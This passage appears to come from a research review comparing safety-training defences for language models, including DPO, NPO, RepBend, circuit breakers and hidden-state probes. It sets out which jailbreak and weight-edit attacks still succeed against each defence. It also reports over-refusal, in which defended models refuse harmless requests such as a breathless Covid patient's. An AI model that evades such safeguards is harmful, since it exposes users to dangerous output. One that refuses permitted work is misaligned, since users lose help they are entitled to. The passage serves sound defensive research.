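The comparison puts DPO at a disadvantage, however. DPO was trained on pairs from 10,000 harmful requests, each with a refusal and a harmful answer, while RepBend also trained on harmless requests and ordinary conversations. If every chosen response is a refusal, a model can lower the DPO loss by refusing everything, which is the problem that compliance–refusal data are meant to prevent. The researchers also searched over many settings for RepBend but list only one for DPO.

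NPO is a better test of the difference between output and hidden-state losses because it trained on both the safe and the unsafe examples. Without access to the model's internals, attackers succeeded less often against NPO than against RepBend, with averages of 1.1% and 3.0% over five sets of requests. The order reversed for attackers with more access:

| Attack on Llama 3 8B Instruct | Original | NPO | RepBend |
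|---|---|---|---|
| Suffix search | 36.9% | 7.5% | 2.5% |
| Attacker writes the start of the response | 85.0% | 20.4% | 4.2% |
| Input embeddings | 79.6% | 51.7% | 3.3% |
| Edit to the weights | 80.3% | 76.9% | 5.9% |

The last row most directly tests the claim that output training leaves unsafe processing in place. After one edit to the weights, the NPO model complied almost as often as the original, so whatever produced harmful answers was still there and easy to reach. The same edit succeeded 33.8% of the time against the released circuit-breaker model. RepBend resisted it much better. However, RepBend's low rate for the embedding attack rose under the stronger test, and a stronger edit might also succeed more often.

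RepBend did not erase the harmful ability either. Yousefpour and colleagues found that the model relearned harmful content when they fine-tuned it on unsafe data. They did not test the DPO model against the edit or any other attack in this table, so these results don't show how a well-designed preference loss would do.

### DPO and steering on equal data

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, September 2026) compares DPO with three steering methods, giving each the same number of examples from one safety dataset. Steering leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the study tests whether changing hidden states directly makes better use of the same amount of data, not whether training with a hidden-state loss does.

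Averaged over three models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters, a role-play jailbreak succeeded 41.1% of the time with neither DPO nor steering, 2.7% after DPO and 30.8% with the best steering method. The other two steering methods had almost no effect. DPO raised over-refusal from 20.5% to 27.7%, and the best steering method raised it about as much. That method also lowered accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 65.9% to 61.6%. On the smallest model, it could match or beat DPO when the researchers had only a small, carefully filtered set of examples, but DPO kept improving as they added more.

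Further fine-tuning also weakened DPO's protection. After Guan and colleagues fine-tuned the models on harmless instructions, the jailbreak's success rate against the DPO models rose from 2.7% to 43.6%. The rate against the models without DPO rose to 73.5%, so DPO still helped, but it had lost much of its benefit. Developers often fine-tune a released model for a particular job, so a defence that weakens this much with further training has limited value.

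To repair this damage, Guan and colleagues trained a probe to recognise harmful responses from the model's hidden states and blocked any response it flagged. On the fine-tuned 14-billion-parameter model with DPO, blocking cut the average success rate of jailbreaks from 50.0% to 4.2%, with a small increase in over-refusal. This supports using preferences and hidden states together, but the study used the preference loss for training and the hidden states only for monitoring.

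Zou and colleagues compared circuit breaking with monitoring. They trained a probe on the same harmful and harmless examples and set its threshold so that both methods refused about the same share of ordinary user requests. Averaged over plain requests and four attacks, the attack success rate on Llama 3 was 32.6% with no defence, 6.8% with the probe and 3.1% with circuit breakers. On Mistral, the figures were 80.6%, 14.3% and 11.2%. The probe therefore achieved most of the reduction that circuit breakers did, and it cannot damage the model's abilities because it doesn't change the weights. But the attackers in this test did not know about the probe or try to fool it.

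No known study trains the same model with DPO, with a hidden-state loss, and with both, using equal data and the same attacks. GRACE combines the two kinds of loss, but its ablation reports separation rather than attack success. Such an experiment would compare the three trained models with the untreated original, and the DPO pairs would have to cover the same harmful and harmless requests as the hidden-state examples. It would take little compute by current standards, since the most demanding version of the triplet method takes up to 12 hours on one high-end processor.

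### Lost abilities and broken answers

Hidden-state training mostly preserves general ability, but RepBend is a large exception. Simko and colleagues found that the released RepBend version of Llama 3 solved 49.1% of GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, while the original model solved 75.4%. The triplet model solved 74.3%, and circuit breakers did as well as the original. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods, RepBend lowered the score for written answers from 46.4% to 2.1%.

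Most of this damage did not show up on multiple-choice tests. RepBend's accuracy on MMLU fell by only 3.5 points, and it scored higher than the original model on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. These tests compare the probabilities the model assigns to given answers, while GSM8K requires it to write a coherent solution over many tokens. Training that breaks the model's output partway through a response will therefore lower its GSM8K score more.

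In one failed solution, the model had to find the total number of ants and bugs in a garden with 50 ants and half as many bugs. It began with the correct calculation, then lapsed into repeated fragments of words. The same thing happened with a problem about a hunter who kills wolves and cougars. Words about killing might have triggered the defence there, but that explanation is less convincing for the ant problem.

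The contrastive loss itself may not have caused the drop. On Mistral, the RepBend model solved 42.2% of the GSM8K problems and the original model solved 41.8%. Yousefpour and colleagues also reported a much smaller drop on Llama 3, from 67.1 to 65.9 on average across eight tests, including GSM8K. A drop of 26 points on GSM8K alone would lower that average by 3.3 points unless other scores rose. The released model may differ from the one in the paper, or the two groups may have run the tests differently. In either case, the result is a reason to test the exact model that people will use.

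In the maths problems, the incoherence intended for harmful requests also affects harmless ones. An automated system may pass a broken solution to another program without detecting the error. Simko and colleagues recommend additional safeguards before such a model is deployed. Yousefpour and colleagues also report that models trained with RepBend sometimes produce gibberish.

### Harmless requests that the model refuses

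Estimates of over-refusal for circuit breakers depend heavily on the test. Zou and colleagues used WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, and found that the refusal rate on Llama 3 rose from 2.2% to 6.2%. *Breaking Circuit Breakers*, a forum post from shortly after the models were released, used OR-Bench prompts, which are harmless but resemble harmful ones, and reported a rise from 4% to 38.5%.

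Both figures appear to be right. In the discussion under *breaking circuit breakers*, one of the investigators reran the WildChat test and got numbers similar to the originals. Few WildChat requests are close to the line between harmless and harmful, so a model can become much more cautious near that line without refusing many of them. The circuit-breaker training data also included XSTest, so a good score on that test is weak evidence of how the model handles other borderline requests.

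The investigator suspected that the model had started reacting to alarming words instead of the meaning of a request. It refused to help someone who had Covid and could barely breathe, apparently because the message ended with "without breaking the law". It also refused to answer a user who said their neighbour was a drug dealer who liked guns. Another participant replied that the model could not simply be matching words, since it correctly refused a request to put one's boss "to sleep forever" and harmful requests in French.

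Refusing oddly worded requests would plainly be a problem for the user who could not breathe, though some participants doubted that it is much of a problem. The investigator also pointed out that the easiest way to catch more harmful requests is to refuse more requests of all kinds. Two defences are therefore comparable only if they refuse harmless requests about equally often, as circuit breakers and the probe did in Zou and colleagues' test.

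The circuit-breaking loss does not seem to make high over-refusal inevitable. The original Llama 3 answered 92.0% of harmless requests written to look like jailbreaks, while the released circuit-breaker model answered 52.4%. When Yousefpour and colleagues retrained circuit breakers with their own data and settings, the model answered 89.2%. The retrained model was also safer on plain harmful requests, but it was more vulnerable to attackers with access to the model, who succeeded 18.0% of the time on average, compared with 10.2% for the released version.

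Simko and colleagues tested their triplet-trained model on knowledge, reasoning and mathematics, but they did not measure how often it refuses harmless requests that sound harmful. Greater general caution could therefore partly explain the strongest text attack's 0% success rate. The loss pulls all harmful states to one place and pushes harmless ones away from it, so it would be especially useful to know how training affects requests near the boundary.

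### Training and tuning

None of these methods slows the finished model, because the adapter's changes can be merged into the weights. The extra computation is in training, which is short. Yousefpour and colleagues used 200 steps to retrain circuit breakers and 450 for RepBend on Llama 3, while the triplet method takes 1,100. Using hard negatives also requires repeatedly training an attack, which Simko and colleagues warn may limit the method's use on models with hundreds of billions of parameters.

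Finding good settings takes more computation than a single run. For RepBend, Yousefpour and colleagues searched over batch size, learning rate, number of steps and the weights of three loss terms. A full grid of the values they list would contain 4,500 combinations, not counting the choice of layers. Evaluation also takes a lot of computation. Training and experiments for the triplet paper took about 2,000 hours of processor time, and the researchers concede that their settings may not be the best. The results on Mistral suggest that a developer who applies one of these methods to a new model would have to repeat at least some of that search.

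### Larger models and agents

Most of the evidence comes from two models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The largest model given a hidden-state loss in these tests was Qwen2.5 14B, to which Yousefpour and colleagues applied RepBend with little tuning. Attack success rates fell from 17.2% to 7.5% on plain HarmBench requests and from 33.1% to 6.7% on WildGuardTest. The model still answered 99.6% of harmless requests that resembled jailbreaks. RepBend also made Gemma 2 2B safer, but the share of these harmless requests it answered fell from 98.8% to 82.8%. Larger models may distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones more easily, but two models from different developers are too few to establish a trend.

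An agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, can do harm without writing any harmful text. Zou and colleagues tested circuit breakers on agents with 100 requests for harmful actions in areas such as fraud and cybercrime. They added examples of harmful tool use to the training data and gave Llama 3 8B access to functions such as sending messages and opening web pages. When they forced the model to begin its response with a function call, circuit breakers reduced compliance by more than 80%, and the model's score on a standard test of ordinary tool use held steady.

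Each of those requests openly asked for something harmful in a single exchange. Agents now work through long tasks in which every step may look harmless, even if the steps combine to cause harm. A hidden-state loss needs labelled examples of the states it is supposed to change, and deciding which states in a long task to label "harmful" is much harder. An agent whose output breaks down in the middle of a task may also leave files half changed or a payment half made, and tests on single responses do not measure this damage.
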